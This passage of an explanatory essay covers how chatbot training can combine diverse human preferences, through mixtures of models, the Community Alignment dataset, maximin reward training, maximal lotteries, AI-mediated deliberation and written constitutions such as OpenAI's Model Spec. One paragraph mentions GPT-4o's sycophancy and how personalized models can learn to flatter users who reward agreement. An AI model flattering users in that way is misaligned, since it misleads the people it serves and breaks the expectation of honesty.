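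A developer can show users the answers from all of these chatbots, let each user pick one chatbot, or choose one at random according to its weight. Random choice preserves variety across many requests, but that variety may not match what raters want. In the summaries example, a set containing one model that ranks medium first and another that ranks short first could match every pairwise split. The developer would then give medium summaries half the time, although no rater likes them best, and would never give long ones. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't rule this out.

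They prefer a small set partly because extreme personalization could reinforce biases and create echo chambers. They didn't test this, but the worry is reasonable. Someone who enjoys agreement will tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and a model personalized to that person can learn to give more of them. In a pooled model, ratings from people who dislike flattery count against such answers, although they didn't prevent GPT-4o's sycophancy. A developer can reduce the risk by personalizing length and tone while keeping accuracy and safety standards the same for everyone. Shirali and colleagues likewise see a case for a single policy where truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

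### Giving raters more to choose from

Personal models, mixtures and calibrated sets can learn only from the answers that raters see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone telling a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular reply. If the chatbot writes only secular replies for raters to compare, the raters' choices can't show which of them would have preferred a religious one.

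To see how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. For most requests, two of the answers expressed opposite values, such as tradition and secular reason, or security and self-expression. The third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's usual answer. People's choices varied widely in every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all of their scores fell on the side of secular reason and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range.

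The survey probably overstates how much people's lasting tastes differ, because each person's score on each scale is based on only about seven requests, and even people choosing at random would get different scores. Chance doesn't explain why all the models lean the same way.

Four separate answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time, on average. When the researchers asked for four answers with diverse values in a single request, this rose to 60%. They then trained models towards each of the four values. Models trained on the separate answers beat the originals in only about half of comparisons, while those trained on the varied answers won about 70 to 90%. An AI judge both picked the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied answers but doesn't measure what people like.

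Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. The typical participant made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 requests. Community Alignment should therefore be a better test of personal models. The gains from these models on PRISM may be small partly because PRISM's answers were too similar for users to express what they wanted.

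Offering variety is easier when people accept several answers. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, the third answer to each request was the top choice for only 14 of 107 requests, but most people found it acceptable for 73 of them. A chatbot that sometimes gave that answer might disappoint few people.

### Protecting the worst-off group

If people must share one thing, a maker can choose the option that leaves the worst-off group as well off as possible. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies this principle, called maximin, to chatbots. The developer sorts users into groups, fits a reward model to each, and trains one chatbot to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards. In the summary example, the maximin choice is the medium length, because only that length gives every group more than zero.

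Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons reveal only differences between a group's rewards, not how well off the group is to begin with. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant gives the poorest students ten points and takes one from the rest. The maximin choice depends on where the students start, even though the comparisons are the same in each case. If all students start at zero, the maximin choice is to leave the grant out, because mentioning it would put the majority at −1. If the poorest students start at −20, the maximin choice is to mention it, because doing so raises them to −10.

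They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this dependence on starting points, and they recommend the simple average. But developers can't learn that average from anonymous comparisons either, so both methods need more information about people than the usual ratings contain.

Maximin also lets the worst-off group determine the result, even if that group is tiny. A small group provides few ratings, so its reward model may be the least reliable. A developer should collect extra ratings from that group before relying on its model.

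### Drawing lots with computed odds

A fair lottery is an old way to settle a choice when no option has a clear claim to win. A maximal lottery, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose for chatbots, sets the odds according to the size of each majority. If one option is drawn from each of two lotteries, the first lottery's margin is the number of voters who prefer its option minus the number who prefer the other. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery has a positive average margin over it.

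*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters whose majorities form a cycle. The results below use the office pictures as the options.

| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lake beats forest | 12 to 11 | 1 |
| Forest beats street | 13 to 10 | 3 |
| Street beats lake | 15 to 8 | 7 |

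In a three-way cycle, each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. The lake, the forest and the street therefore have chances of 3, 7 and 1 in 11, or 27%, 64% and 9%. The average margin between this lottery and always choosing the lake is zero, because the forest loses to the lake by 1 vote and comes up 7 times in 11, while the street beats the lake by 7 votes and comes up once in 11. The average margin is also zero against always choosing the forest or always choosing the street. If all three margins were equal, each picture would have a one in three chance.

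Other methods produce different winners in this election. The street has the highest Borda count. The lake wins under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. The forest wins under a method that ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle.

In a maximal lottery, adding near copies of an option doesn't change the total chance of picking that kind of option, whereas splitting green into two shades changed the Borda scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also prove that Nash learning approximates a maximal lottery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews such proposals and cautions that some of the links between voting theory and chatbot training are not yet settled practice.

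If one option beats every other, a maximal lottery always picks it, even if it wins by only 51 to 49, so minorities get no share. The twenty listeners would always hear the typical song. A town that wants each group to have a chance in proportion to its size could draw one resident at random and let that person choose the mural.

### Deliberation

People can also talk before they choose, which may change both their preferences and the options. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a personal reward model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a statement. The members then criticize it,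 and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

In the research, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. That lead is modest, and endorsing a statement is easier than living with a decision. A vague statement may win wide approval because it leaves out the real dispute, much as kitsch pleases many people by avoiding anything difficult. A council could test for this by asking the group to turn its statement into a specific design or rule and then vote on the result.

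### Written standards

An author can be a painter or a company that writes principles for its chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic's early method, constitutional AI, used a list of such principles called a constitution. Conitzer and colleagues explain that a model first answers a request, then revises its answer several times, each time following a principle drawn from the list. Training on the final versions teaches the model to write such answers directly. Next, a model compares two answers using some of the principles, and its judgements replace human ratings in training a reward model.

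Having a model judge answers against a written constitution avoids averaging the tastes of many raters, but the problems of optimization remain. If the judging model slightly prefers long answers, training can exaggerate that preference just as it exaggerates a human one. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution that gives more space to reasons and less to separate rules.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't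 cover. With fewer written rules, the models' style may depend more on the rest of their training, including any pooled ratings that OpenAI still uses.

### Who chooses the author

If developers use a written standard, they have to decide whose preferences count when they write it. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide who has a say, what kind of answers to request and how to combine them. They point out that the researchers who introduced constitutional AI admitted choosing their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way". A developer could instead select a representative panel, as some citizens' assemblies do, or let the people affected elect representatives or delegate their votes. Conitzer and colleagues think this would be fairer, make people more willing to accept the result, and catch mistakes that a narrower group might miss.

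Their argument is strong for rules that everyone must live under, but a public vote on separate principles could repeat the mistakes of the art polls. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them one by one. This kind of vote can approve conflicting principles, such as always respecting a user's wishes and always preventing harm. Conitzer and colleagues accept that naive methods can give inconsistent results, but reply that social choice theory offers ways to prevent them.

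The public could choose between complete drafts. Several authors or small panels would each write a whole constitution and work out how its principles fit together. Voters would then compare how chatbots trained on each draft handle the same difficult requests. This is expensive, and whoever selects the authors still has a lot of power, so the selection should be public and open to challenge.

The same procedure would suit the town with one wall. An artist working alone may impose a taste that few residents share, and people who dislike a mural can't avoid it as they could a novel. The council could commission four designs from artists with different styles, display them at full size, and hold the vote after residents have walked past them for a month. The ballot should also include the option of leaving the wall bare.
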